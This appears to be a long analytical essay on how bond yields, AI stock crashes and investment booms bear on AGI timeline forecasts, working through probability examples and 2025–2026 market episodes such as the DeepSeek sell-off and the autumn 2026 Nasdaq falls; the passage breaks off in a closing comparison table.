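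These studies pick dates on which something happened in AI and measure how bond yields moved. Even if they settled whether good AI news raises or lowers yields, a forecaster who sees yields fall would still have to work backwards and estimate how probable it is that good AI news was the cause.

Suppose that good AI news lowers yields by an average of 10 basis points over several weeks, and that other factors move yields over the same period with a standard deviation of 25 basis points. Averaging across thirty separate releases would reduce the standard error to about 4.6 points, so a researcher would detect the effect. In a single window, however, a fall of 10 points is only 1.08 times as probable with good AI news as without it. A forecaster who thought good news 50% likely should move to 52%. A fall of 40 points would justify 64%, but only if the forecaster had ruled out other obvious causes,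 such as a weak jobs report or a hint from the Federal Reserve. The forecaster would still have to work out what good news implies for the date of AGI.

Very high real rates would be more informative. In the thirty-year example, a 10% yield would mean that investors were about 90% sure of explosive growth or extinction, and few other things could push yields that high in a country whose debt people still trusted. No fall could be equally strong evidence in the other direction, because investors who gave transformative AI no chance would still want a 2% yield.

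## How investment booms and busts change the pace of AI progress

A crash can delay AGI by reducing funding, even if it reveals nothing about the technology. During the sell-off of autumn 2026, Pretentious Penguin (2026), a user of the discussion site LessWrong, wondered in *How likely is financial market skepticism to substantially delay ASI?* whether superintelligence might be likely within one to five years if investment continued, but investors would refuse to pay for the computing power. Whether the delay would be substantial depends on how much a fall in share prices reduces the laboratories' funding, and how soon.

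### From share prices to research

A fall in share prices raises a company's cost of capital, which is what it has to offer investors in exchange for money. If a company worth $100 billion raises $10 billion by selling new shares, its existing owners give up about 9% of the company. If the share price halves before the sale, they give up about 17% to raise the same amount. Lenders also tend to ask for more interest, because the company would find it harder to repay them by selling shares.

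Companies that rely on debt are the most exposed. CoreWeave buys AI chips, largely with borrowed money, and rents them to laboratories. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports that the yield on its bonds due in 2031 rose to almost 18% in late November 2026. Yet the company took out a new $4.3 billion loan in early December, and lenders offered far more than it wanted, according to the German market report *CoreWeave, Nebius, IREN*. The yield on a company's old bonds is therefore an unreliable guide to whether it can still borrow.

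Credit can also tighten before share prices fall. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that AI companies worldwide issued $23 billion of debt in September 2026, down from $113 billion in June. The Nasdaq reached its record later, in October.

Private investors usually react more slowly than public markets. A startup founder told the newsletter Newcomer that private investors change their behaviour only after public markets have been weak for about nine months, when the investors begin to doubt that they can raise their next fund. Some companies could also still raise money from public investors during the sell-off. Anthropic raised $91 billion when it listed its shares, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?*.

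The largest spenders can pay for most of their data centres out of their own income. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reported that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 13% in a day after its results. Google did not change its spending plan, however. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

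However, these companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was $62 billion over the previous twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. If they invest an extra $250 billion or more in 2027, they will have to earn much more or raise money from investors. A long slump could therefore reduce spending in 2027 or 2028 even though the sell-off barely changed it in 2026.

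Money then takes time to become computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the delay grows with the size of the investment. These figures come from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*:

| What a laboratory has to do | Investment in computing power | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
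| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Pay for a major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Pay for a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

In November 2026, analysts at the bank UBS made a similar assumption about timing when they estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity they expected the United States to add in 2028 (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026).

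Laboratories use computing power to train models and to run experiments that lead to algorithmic progress, which means getting better results from the same computing power. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Slowdown After 2028* guessed, with low confidence, that if laboratories stopped adding computing power and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve, partly because they would learn to make better use of the chips and people they already had. If a company cancels a data centre in late 2026 that was due to open in 2028, research might not slow noticeably until about 2030.

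### Todd's argument about a crash

In 2024, Todd argued that a crash in AI shares could modestly lengthen timelines by making it harder for AI companies to raise money, especially startups without revenue. A 50% fall might delay transformative AI by a couple of years. Todd didn't separate the effect of lost funding from what the crash might reveal about demand for AI.

One reader thought that a crash might slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet, because AI progress relies on exponential growth in computing power and in the number of researchers, and a crash would interrupt both. Todd answered that past investment had already paid for much of the coming growth in computing power. If companies cut their spending, the effects might not appear for a couple of years, and new advances might have attracted more investment by then. After this reply, the reader thought it less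 likely that falling investment and slower progress would reinforce each other.

Todd's answer is persuasive for a short slump, but in a long one the delay only postpones the loss. A 50% fall in share prices that lasts six months could matter less than a 25% fall that lasts five years, and nobody can tell when a crash begins how long prices will stay down. Todd also acknowledged that, since the post first appeared, companies had come to rely more on debt and were investing much more relative to their revenue. Both changes make a deep cut in spending more likely after a crash.

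If a crash reduces funding, AI progress takes two years or more to slow, so the lost funding should barely change the early part of a forecast. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within two years can keep that figure almost unchanged, even if they lower their probability for 2035 by several points.

### How much slower growth delays AGI

The most explicit estimate comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure progress by time horizon, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability, where length means the time a person would need. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months. The computing power that laboratories used for research also grew at a steady rate. In their model:

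growth of time horizon = e × (growth of computing power + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Here e is a constant, estimated at about 0.45. Algorithmic efficiency improves through experiments, but new ideas get harder to find, so steady improvement takes ever more computing power. The growth rate of efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of computing power. If computing power grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. If the work of human researchers, whose numbers might keep growing, is included, the reduction is about 45% instead of 50%.

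Whitfill and colleagues checked whether e is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family were trained in nearly the same way. On logarithmic scales, training compute explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within each group of results. But two families are a small sample, most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the gains seemed to level off for the largest models.

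A slowdown delays distant milestones most. Suppose growth in computing power halves two years from now, and the pace of AI progress immediately halves with it. A milestone due in two years still arrives on time. A milestone due in four years has two years of work left when the slowdown begins. That work now takes four years, so the milestone arrives two years late. By the same calculation, a milestone due in ten years arrives eight years late.

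Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's 2025 projections of its own spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than if the trend continued. The delays would be longer if returns to computing power diminish. Because the projections predate the spending of 2026, the proportional relationship is more useful than the dates.

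The model assumes that computing power, not the supply of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster without more chips. The model also assumes that progress adjusts quickly when growth changes, within months at past growth rates. The LessWrong commenter expected the adjustment to take years. If the commenter is right, AGI has more time to arrive before a bust slows research.

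*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes an update to the AI Futures Project's model, which allows AI to speed up AI research. The update moved the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI far more productive than a laboratory's best programmers, from January 2027 to December 2031. Projecting slower growth in the leading company's computing power and workforce accounted for about one of those five years. Counting the computing power that experiments use, which the older version had ignored, added about another. Reasonable disagreements about spending can therefore move a forecast by a year, even without a crash.

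Progress can also slow without a bust if spending stops growing. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year, mostly because companies were spending more. At that pace, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Once budgets stop rising, computing power grows only because chips get cheaper and better, at 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase that the post expected between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years.

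Epoch AI expects a slowdown for a different reason. Investors want to see returns from one expansion before they pay for the next, and each tenfold increase in scale makes them wait about a year longer. With these delays, a single laboratory would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing power around 2035 instead of 2030. Epoch AI acknowledges that the effect could be half as large and that companies sometimes build much faster, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

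### Why a bust might matter more than a boom

Many timeline models already assume that spending will keep growing. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* uses projected investment as an input. The *Compute Forecast* supporting the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario projects that the world's AI computing power will grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027, and the leading company's 3.4-fold. A boom that matches the projected growth leaves the forecast unchanged, while a bust pushes it later.

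Moving a forecast more for a bust than for a boom is consistent only if the forecaster has already allowed for a bust. Suppose AGI's expected date is 2033 if spending keeps growing and 2037 if it collapses, and a collapse has a 20% chance. Today's forecast should then be late 2033 (2033.8). A collapse would move it 3.2 years later, and ruling one out would move it 0.8 years earlier. A forecaster who says 2033.0 today has left out the risk of a collapse. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* projects that growth will continue until 2030, but lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons it might not.

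Other models include a slowdown. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* has growth in the world's AI computing power falling from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print chips. Someone who relies on that model already expects a moderate slowdown, and should move their AGI forecast earlier if rapid growth continues.

Shortages also limit what extra spending can buy during a boom. Thoelcke (2026) reported in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* that CoreWeave had largely sold out its capacity through 2027, and that prices for older chips had risen by 30% to 50% in one quarter. Oracle charged customers 20% more when it renewed expiring capacity. Samsung, which makes memory chips, had a record profit margin of 72% in spring 2026, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results*. Part of any extra spending would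 go to these suppliers as profit. High prices encourage them to expand, but a new chip factory takes four or five years, so some of the added computing power may arrive after the boom has ended.

Chip shortages also soften the effect of a bust. If laboratories want twice as many chips as exist and a bust halves their demand, they still buy every chip. If demand falls further, chips get cheaper. The commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected Nvidia's profit margins to mostly disappear by 2030, which would cut the cost of data centres that use its chips by 30% to 60%. After a 50% cut, half the budget would buy as much computing power as before. But those margins can disappear only once, and according to a calculation in a reply, this would save less than three of the 22 years.

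Data centres also stay in use after a crash, like the capital in Caballero's account of the AI boom. In the third quarter, about 65% of Google's investment in technical infrastructure went into servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest into data centres, which last seven to 40 years. This durability is a reason to give booms more weight than busts. However, in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, research gradually slows down if the stock of chips stops growing, even though the existing chips can keep today's AI models running.

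A bust might make existing computing capacity cheap for laboratories, as bankrupt owners sell their data centres. This hadn't happened by late November 2026. Newcomer reported that companies like CoreWeave, whose lenders were demanding more collateral, were asking some customers to pay up to half of a contract in advance. Many of these companies had previously required no advance payment. Capacity becomes cheap only if demand for it falls, and in autumn 2026 customers were still waiting for capacity even though investors were pulling back.

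Private investors or governments could replace some of the lost money, but the sums are very large. *CoreWeave, Nebius, IREN* puts OpenAI's commitments for computing power at about $750 billion until 2030. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in November, no higher than in September. Even a share sale as large as Anthropic's would cover only about an eighth of those commitments. A state programme could be bigger, and Epoch AI mentions an "AI Manhattan Project" as one way to speed up construction, but a forecaster would need evidence that a government intended to pay for one.

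The best reason to expect a small effect from a bust is that AI may speed up its own research. In most simulations of the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, most of the progress towards AGI comes from software. If AI is already speeding up research substantially, a bust that slows research in 2030 may come too late to matter. But experiments still need chips, so computing power could limit this effect. In 38% of the model's simulations, once AI has fully automated the research, better research judgement alone makes progress accelerate without more computing power. In the median case, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before, so more computing power remains important.

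### Doubling and halving planned spending

Suppose a laboratory plans to double its computing power every year, and AGI will take 64 times as much as the laboratory has now. The laboratory would reach that level in six years, because a 64-fold increase is six doublings. Returns are logarithmic, meaning each doubling brings AGI closer by the same amount, however much it costs.

If the laboratory spends twice as much as planned in every future year and prices stay the same, it reaches AGI in five years instead of six. If it spends half as much, it takes seven. Here, a boom and a downturn move the forecast by exactly equal amounts when one multiplies spending by the same factor that the other divides it by. Equal percentage changes have unequal effects. A 50% increase in spending would bring AGI only seven months nearer, while a 50% cut would delay it by twelve.

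Now suppose chipmakers and power companies can supply at most 25% more computing power than the laboratory planned to buy, so spending beyond that only raises prices.

| Change in spending | Computing power compared with the plan | Change in AGI date |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles, no ceiling | 200% | 12 months earlier |
| Doubles, with the ceiling | 125% | 4 months earlier |
| Halves, same prices | 50% | 12 months later |
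| Halves, prices fall by 30% | 71% | 6 months later |

With the ceiling, halving the budget delays AGI by three times as much as doubling it brings AGI forward. If chips also become 30% cheaper in a bust, the ratio drops to 1.5. If their price halved, the bust would cause no delay, and the boom would have the larger effect.

These examples change the level of spending but not its growth rate. If computing power quadruples every year instead of doubling, AGI arrives in three years instead of six. If it grows by only 41% a year, half the original rate on a logarithmic scale, AGI takes twelve years. Even without a ceiling, then, the slower rate delays AGI by six years, while the faster rate brings it three years nearer. A one-off cut followed by normal growth delays this laboratory by a year, so whether growth resumes matters much more than how deep the first cut is.

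### Counting one crash only once

When a crash both gives forecasters information about AI progress and cuts funding for it, they can easily mistake part of one effect for the other. For example, a chipmaker's shares may fall because investors expect AI laboratories to buy fewer chips. A forecaster who treats the whole fall as bad news about AI capability, and then adds a delay because laboratories will have fewer chips, counts the drop in chip purchases twice.

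One way to avoid this is to write down the chance of AGI for each combination of technology and spending. The following probabilities of AGI by 2035 are illustrative:

| | Spending keeps growing | Spending collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Current methods are promising | 70% | 50% |
| Current methods are disappointing | 20% | 10% |

Suppose the forecaster thinks it 50% likely that the methods are promising and 80% likely that spending will keep growing, and treats the two as independent. The overall forecast is 42%. After a crash, they lower the first probability to 45% and the second to 40%.

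| What the forecaster revises | Chance of AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.0% |
| Only the opinion of the methods | 39.6% |
| Only the expected spending | 36.0% |
| Both | 33.8% |

If the forecaster learns that the crash came entirely from local bans on data centres, their confidence in the methods should return to 50% and their forecast to 36%. Staying at 33.8% would mean treating a construction problem as evidence about the technology. The LessWrong commenter likewise explicitly set aside whatever a slowdown in computing power might reveal about AI when estimating how long the slowdown would take to affect research.

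One crash can also produce several rounds of news. Share prices fall first, then lenders withdraw, companies cancel data centres, and two years later computing power grows more slowly. A forecaster who added the full delay when prices fell should adjust again only if a later stage differs from what they expected. If they assumed that companies would cut spending by 30% and the cut turns out to be 10%, the announcement of the cut should bring their AGI date nearer.

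Published spending plans are a better guide than share prices to how market moves affect AI funding. When Alphabet's shares fell almost 13%, the company kept its 2026 spending plan and still expected to spend significantly more in 2027. A forecaster who knew this had little reason to expect the fall to delay AGI by reducing funding.

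## Market moves of 2025 and 2026, examined one by one

AI shares can fall on news of progress towards AGI. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's share price fell almost 17%, cutting the chipmaker's value by nearly $600 billion. *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (Kahn, 2025) attributes the fall to the Chinese startup DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models seemed to match the best American ones at a fraction of the training cost. The Nasdaq 100 fell 3% that day, and Insurance Journal (2026) reports that investors also sold shares in electricity companies that were profiting from data centres.

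### Why cheaper AI could hurt a chip seller

DeepSeek said training V3 took 2.8 million hours of chip time, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. In the newsletter Understanding AI, Timothy Lee compared this with roughly 30 million hours for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, and wasn't sure Meta's model was any better.

In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, better algorithms lengthen the tasks AI can complete, just as more computing power does. A tenfold gain in efficiency would make those tasks about 2.8 times as long, an increase that took about ten months at the pace of 2019 to 2025. Efficiency improves every year, so a forecaster should already have expected part of this gain. The unexpected part was a reason to forecast an earlier date for AGI.

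The effect on Nvidia depends on how much more AI people use when it gets cheaper. If each task needs a tenth as many chips and people run three times as many tasks, they need 30% as many chips as before. If they run ten times as many tasks, demand for chips stays the same, and if they run thirty times as many, it triples. Kahn expected demand to rise, citing the Jevons paradox, in which people often use more of a resource in total when they can use it more efficiently. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the same argument that day.

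Both effects depend on DeepSeek's figures being right. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said DeepSeek had secretly obtained 50,000 of Nvidia's advanced H100 chips. If DeepSeek had used them to train its models, the gain in efficiency would have been smaller, and so would the threat to Nvidia.

Lee doubted that DeepSeek had caused the fall. DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips, and R1 had come out a week earlier, on 20 January. Lee thought it more plausible that someone had tipped off traders about President Trump's plan for tariffs on Taiwanese chips, which Trump announced later on the 27th. Shares in TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, fell 12% that day, and neither company's shares plunged again after the announcement. Lee acknowledged that he couldn't prove this.

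The week's delay is weaker evidence than it seems, because more than a million people downloaded DeepSeek's app over the weekend before the fall, and many investors may have first heard of the company then. The fall in electricity companies' shares also fits the DeepSeek explanation better, since a tariff on chips would affect those companies only indirectly.

If Lee's explanation is right, the fall was not evidence about AI capability, though tariffs might delay AGI slightly by making chips more expensive. Under the usual explanation, the news that caused the fall was evidence for an earlier AGI date, but a forecaster who had read DeepSeek's technical reports the week before already knew this and had no reason to revise again on the 27th.

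The fall could have delayed AGI through the funding route if technology companies had decided they needed fewer data centres, but they spent more. By January 2026, analysts expected Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to invest about $475 billion that year, and by the autumn the four companies were planning at least $720 billion. Nvidia's shares rose 58% in the year after the fall.

There is no Metaculus reading from just before the fall to compare with one from just after it. A copy of Anthony's question from no later than 22 February 2025 has a median of April 2030, and by late October the median was June 2033. The forecast date for AGI therefore moved about three years later during a year when AI shares mostly did well.

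### Software companies and capable agents

Software companies could provide a clearer case of a fall that signals faster progress. Suppose a company charges for each office worker who uses its program. If an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, can write a replacement program or do the worker's job, the company loses customers. Its shares then fall because AI has become more capable, and a forecaster should forecast AGI sooner. If software shares rose because agents had disappointed their users, that would be a reason to forecast AGI later.

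Investors had grounds for such a fear in early 2026. The AI Futures Project reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion by early February, nine months after its release. Two of the project's forecasters also brought forward their median dates for an automated coder, an AI so useful that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

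The Metaculus median for AGI also moved earlier, from April 2033 on 26 February (Longterm Wiki, *Metaculus Question*) to September 2032 on 15 March (Longterm Wiki, *Metaculus AGI Question*). If software shares fell in those weeks because investors feared AI agents, a forecaster who treated the fall as bad news about AI would have moved their AGI forecast in the wrong direction.

Software shares can also fall for other reasons, such as higher interest rates. A forecaster can compare companies whose products an agent could easily copy with companies that own data or licences an agent can't reproduce. If shares in both groups fall equally, agents are probably not the main reason.

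### The rally in chip and memory shares

Shares in makers of memory chips, which hold the data that AI processors work on, rose far more than most AI shares in the first half of 2026. Outlook Business (2026) reports gains since January of about 244% for Micron, more than 200% for SK Hynix and 125% for Samsung. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 large chip companies, reached a record in June.

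A shortage can raise profits this much without adding much computing power. Suppose a company sells 100 memory chips at $10 each and they cost $8 each to make, so it earns $200. If a shortage raises the price to $15 and the company makes 110 chips, it earns $770. Its profit has almost quadrupled, but its customers get only 10% more memory. SK Hynix's record operating margin of 72% in the first quarter of 2026 suggests that much of the memory boom came from higher prices.

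Share prices also suggest that investors considered the profits temporary. *Die besten Halbleiter-Aktien 2026* (2026), a German ranking of chip shares, reports that on 4 December Micron's price was 4.2 times its expected yearly earnings, while the price of AMD, which designs AI processors, was 30 times. If investors want a return of 10% a year and the companies pay out all their earnings, the Gordon growth model implies that investors expected Micron's earnings to shrink by about 14% a year and AMD's to grow by about 7%. Both prices had fallen a long way since June. But even at its June peak, before it fell 65%, the share price of Sandisk, another memory maker, was less than ten times the earnings that analysts forecast in December.

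If the memory rally had mainly reflected news that AGI was nearer, Nvidia's stock should have risen more. The German ranking's figures imply that it was up only about 28% for the year even at its October high. These comparisons can't separate the causes exactly, but they suggest that scarcity explains more of the memory rally than AI progress does.

The memory shortage is still some evidence about AI, because it arose partly from customers wanting more AI than chipmakers had planned for. The rally was therefore a reason to move AGI forecasts slightly earlier through the information route. High prices also encourage chipmakers to expand, which was a reason for another slight move earlier through the funding route.

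On 16 August, after the rally, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly. They had begun using AI companies' revenue as an input, along with estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. The last available Metaculus reading from the first half of the year is from 15 March, so it can't show how forecasters there responded to the June peak.

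The rally reversed in early July. The chip index fell 12% in two trading sessions while the Dow Jones index of large American companies reached a record (Constantin, 2026, *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days*). Investors were moving their money from chipmakers to software companies. If they had been avoiding software companies because they feared agents, their return might mean that agents had improved less than they expected. If they only wanted cheaper shares, or to take profits before quarterly results, the fall is not evidence about AGI. There is no Metaculus reading for those weeks either.

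### The sell-off of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite set a record on 6 October, then made large moves in both directions over the next two months. *AI stocks rally ahead of Meta earnings* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that investors sold in mid-October because they doubted that the AI boom could last, and that they were buying chip shares again by 19 October.

The Nasdaq fell 5.52% on 5 November, its steepest one-day drop since April 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Cathie Wood Says AI Slowdown Could Strengthen the Boom*. Nvidia lost more than 9%. Two days earlier, Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, and investors expected them to make it harder to build data centres. Scripps News' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) reported that the losses were concentrated in companies tied to data-centre construction.

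On Friday 20 November the Nasdaq fell another 5.28%, erasing its gains for the year, the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah reported. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned after a personal scandal. Nvidia reinstated him on Monday, and the Nasdaq-100, an index of the exchange's largest non-financial companies, rose more than 6% that day. *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that chip shares lost most of their gain the next day.

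The largest fall that people quote for the sell-off was measured during trading on Wednesday 25 November, when the broadcaster CNA (2026) reported that the chip index was more than 43% below its June record. The Nasdaq-100 also fell by about 5% at one point that day, to 24,910, but The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026) reports that it recovered to close near 26,047, only slightly lower than the day before. A forecaster who moved their AGI date later in response to the fall would have had to reverse most of that change by the close.

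The Nasdaq-100 ended November at 27,065, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026). It was still up about 7% for the year. The chip index fell 2.6% on 2 December and rose 3.9% the next day, as The Business Times' *As Nvidia slips, US and Singapore chip stocks make a comeback* reported. On 4 December Nvidia and AMD each fell about 8% by midday, which finanzen.at's *Stock Market Midday, Dec. 4* (2026) attributed to doubts about AI profits and possible delays in financial reporting.

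### Which causes of the sell-off matter for AGI

Investors and journalists named at least seven causes for the autumn sell-off, and only one of them could be evidence about AI capability:

| Stated cause | Evidence about AI capability | Effect on money and chips for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Midterm elections | None | Could slow data-centre construction for years |
| Companies' debts | None | Could cut spending by companies that borrow heavily |
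| Doubts that AI spending will pay off | Weak | Could cut spending generally |
| Inflation and interest rates | None | Make borrowing more expensive |
| New tariffs | None | Make imported equipment more expensive |
| Nvidia's leadership | None | Small unless it disrupts the supply of chips |
| Forced sales by hedge funds | None | Small if prices recover |

The elections probably matter most for AGI dates, because regulation could lower the growth rate of computing power for years, which delays AGI far more than a one-off cut. Metaculus users seem to agree that regulation matters more than funding. In March, strong American regulation had 52 votes on a list of factors that might affect the AGI date, and a loss of funding after a bubble bursts had 16. The elections' effect was still uncertain in November, since the new majorities don't take office until January and nobody had imposed a national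 halt on construction.

Slower construction might prevent a worse delay later. The fund manager Cathie Wood argued that shortages of power and chips would make the boom last longer by forcing companies to spend more carefully. As evidence, Wood noted that the cost of insuring large technology companies' debt against default had fallen slightly after the election. But by 25 November, CNA reported that this cost had reached record levels for Alphabet, Oracle, SpaceX and CoreWeave.

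Worries about debt fit the pattern of losses well. Shares in CoreWeave and its competitor Nebius, which both borrow heavily, fell 22% and 45% in November, according to the Taiwanese report *黃仁勳復職也沒用？* from 聯合新聞網. Amazon and Meta, which can pay for much more of their investment themselves, were roughly flat. If investors had simply lost faith in AI, shares in the technology's largest buyers should have fallen further, although Amazon and Meta also have large businesses that don't depend on it.

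Interest rates explain less than they seem to. The chief market strategist at the investment firm Man Group considered rates and the elections the main causes and Huang's departure secondary. Inflation had reached 3.8%, and some investors feared that the Federal Reserve would raise short-term rates in December. But the yield on ten-year government bonds had fallen below 4.9% by late November, half a percentage point under its October high. Lower bond yields should raise share prices if nothing else changes.

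That fall in yields came in weeks of striking AI news, as one would expect from Andrews and Farboodi's results. 聯合新聞網 gives the simpler explanation that investors who sold shares wanted somewhere safe to put their money.

Of the stated causes, only the doubts about profit could concern what AI can do, and those were mostly about whether companies had overpaid for data centres. Shares in the server maker HPE fell 16.3% on 24 November after it raised its revenue forecast. Dell fell 5.7% during trading the next day, despite raising its forecasts for the third time that year. Technology shares worldwide were trading at less than 13 times expected earnings, about half the January ratio and the lowest since 2012. The Nasdaq-100 was close to its January level, so analysts' forecasts of technology earnings must have roughly doubled. Investors apparently either doubted that those earnings would last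 or wanted a higher return for the risk.

Analysts blamed much of November's turbulence on hedge funds that had bought AI shares with borrowed money and were forced to sell. Forced sales can make prices fall further than the news justifies, as in the earlier example of an investor with a capped loan.

Politicians may also respond differently to crashes and booms. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reported that the market fell so far that President Trump intervened to have Huang reinstated. If a government steps in after large falls but not after large rises, crashes do less harm to AI funding. But one large investor thought this intervention would backfire by strengthening the political reaction against AI.

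### Falling shares and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On the day the Nasdaq fell 5.28%, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

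Also on 20 November, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published new measurements. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describes the trend: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Two days later Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", according to *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

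The proof surprised forecasters. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that a week earlier, the Metaculus forecast for a proof was 2035, and in July it had been in the 2040s, though many participants don't update their answers often. Afterwards, betting odds that another famous problem, P versus NP, would be settled before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. To justify that jump, the new evidence would have to be at least 19 times as likely if the problem will be settled by then as if it won't. Mowshowitz thought the jump was an overreaction, though he also thought 5% had been too low.

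The available AGI forecasts moved by less. Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65% in late November, amid a series of scientific results from AI. That change corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.86.

Suppose Legg's 65% reflects only the scientific results, and the forecaster then takes account of a 40% fall in AI shares. In the earlier example, where capability news accounted for a tenth of the variance in share prices, such a fall lowered a 50% forecast to about 47%. It would lower a 65% forecast to about 62%. To cancel the effect of the scientific results, the fall would have to be 1.86 times as probable if AGI comes after 2028 as if it comes before. That is hard to believe when the leading explanations for the fall are elections and debt.

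It is also hard to tell whether investors thought the proof mattered. The independent checks came on Saturday, when markets were closed. The Nasdaq-100 rose more than 6% when trading resumed on Monday, but Huang was reinstated that same morning. Anthropic went public on 19 November, and by the 25th its shares were trading as much as 11% below the offering price, even though its model had just helped settle the most famous problem in mathematics.

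A proof earns no money directly, and skill at mathematics may not carry over to ordinary work. *Understanding AI* suggested that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Breakthroughs might lower share prices by alarming voters and making regulation more likely. Wang's post drew angry responses from both Jon Favreau, a former speechwriter for President Obama, and the conservative commentator Megyn Kelly. If such alarm does lower prices, a fall in AI shares could be a sign that AI is advancing quickly, which would suggest AGI will come sooner, but the regulation could also delay AGI by restricting data centres.

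Some forecasters had already shortened their AGI timelines considerably during the sell-off. On 10 November, five days after the Nasdaq fell 5.52%, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's previous median had been about 2030, according to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

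Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and that AI itself had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In August, the chance of an AI-driven acceleration that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

The forecast for 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so Lifland and colleagues could ignore the elections' effect on the chance of regulation. Someone who wants to know when AGI will actually arrive has to account for the risk that regulation slows development. They might accept everything in the November update and still move their AGI forecast somewhat later because of the elections.

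The writer Ramez Naam, whose doubts about exponential graphs Hanania had cited, did not accept the update. He published a detailed criticism, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, on the day that Alpöge announced the proof. It uses data that OpenAI and Google released about how their own staff use AI. From June to October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than influential forecasts had implied. Naam and the AI Futures Project disagreed about which measurements of AI to trust, and a share price could not have settled that disagreement.

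The Metaculus AGI median isn't available for October or November, so it's unclear whether the larger group of forecasters there followed the market, the mathematics or neither.

### Six market moves compared

The table gives the direction in which each move should have shifted an AGI forecast, judging by the explanations that people offered:

| Market move | Leading explanations | Information route | Funding route | Forecasts at the time |
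|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025: Nvidia falls 17% in a day | Cheaper AI; possibly tariffs | Sooner, or no change | Slightly later at first, but spending rose | Metaculus: April 2030 by 22 February; no earlier reading |
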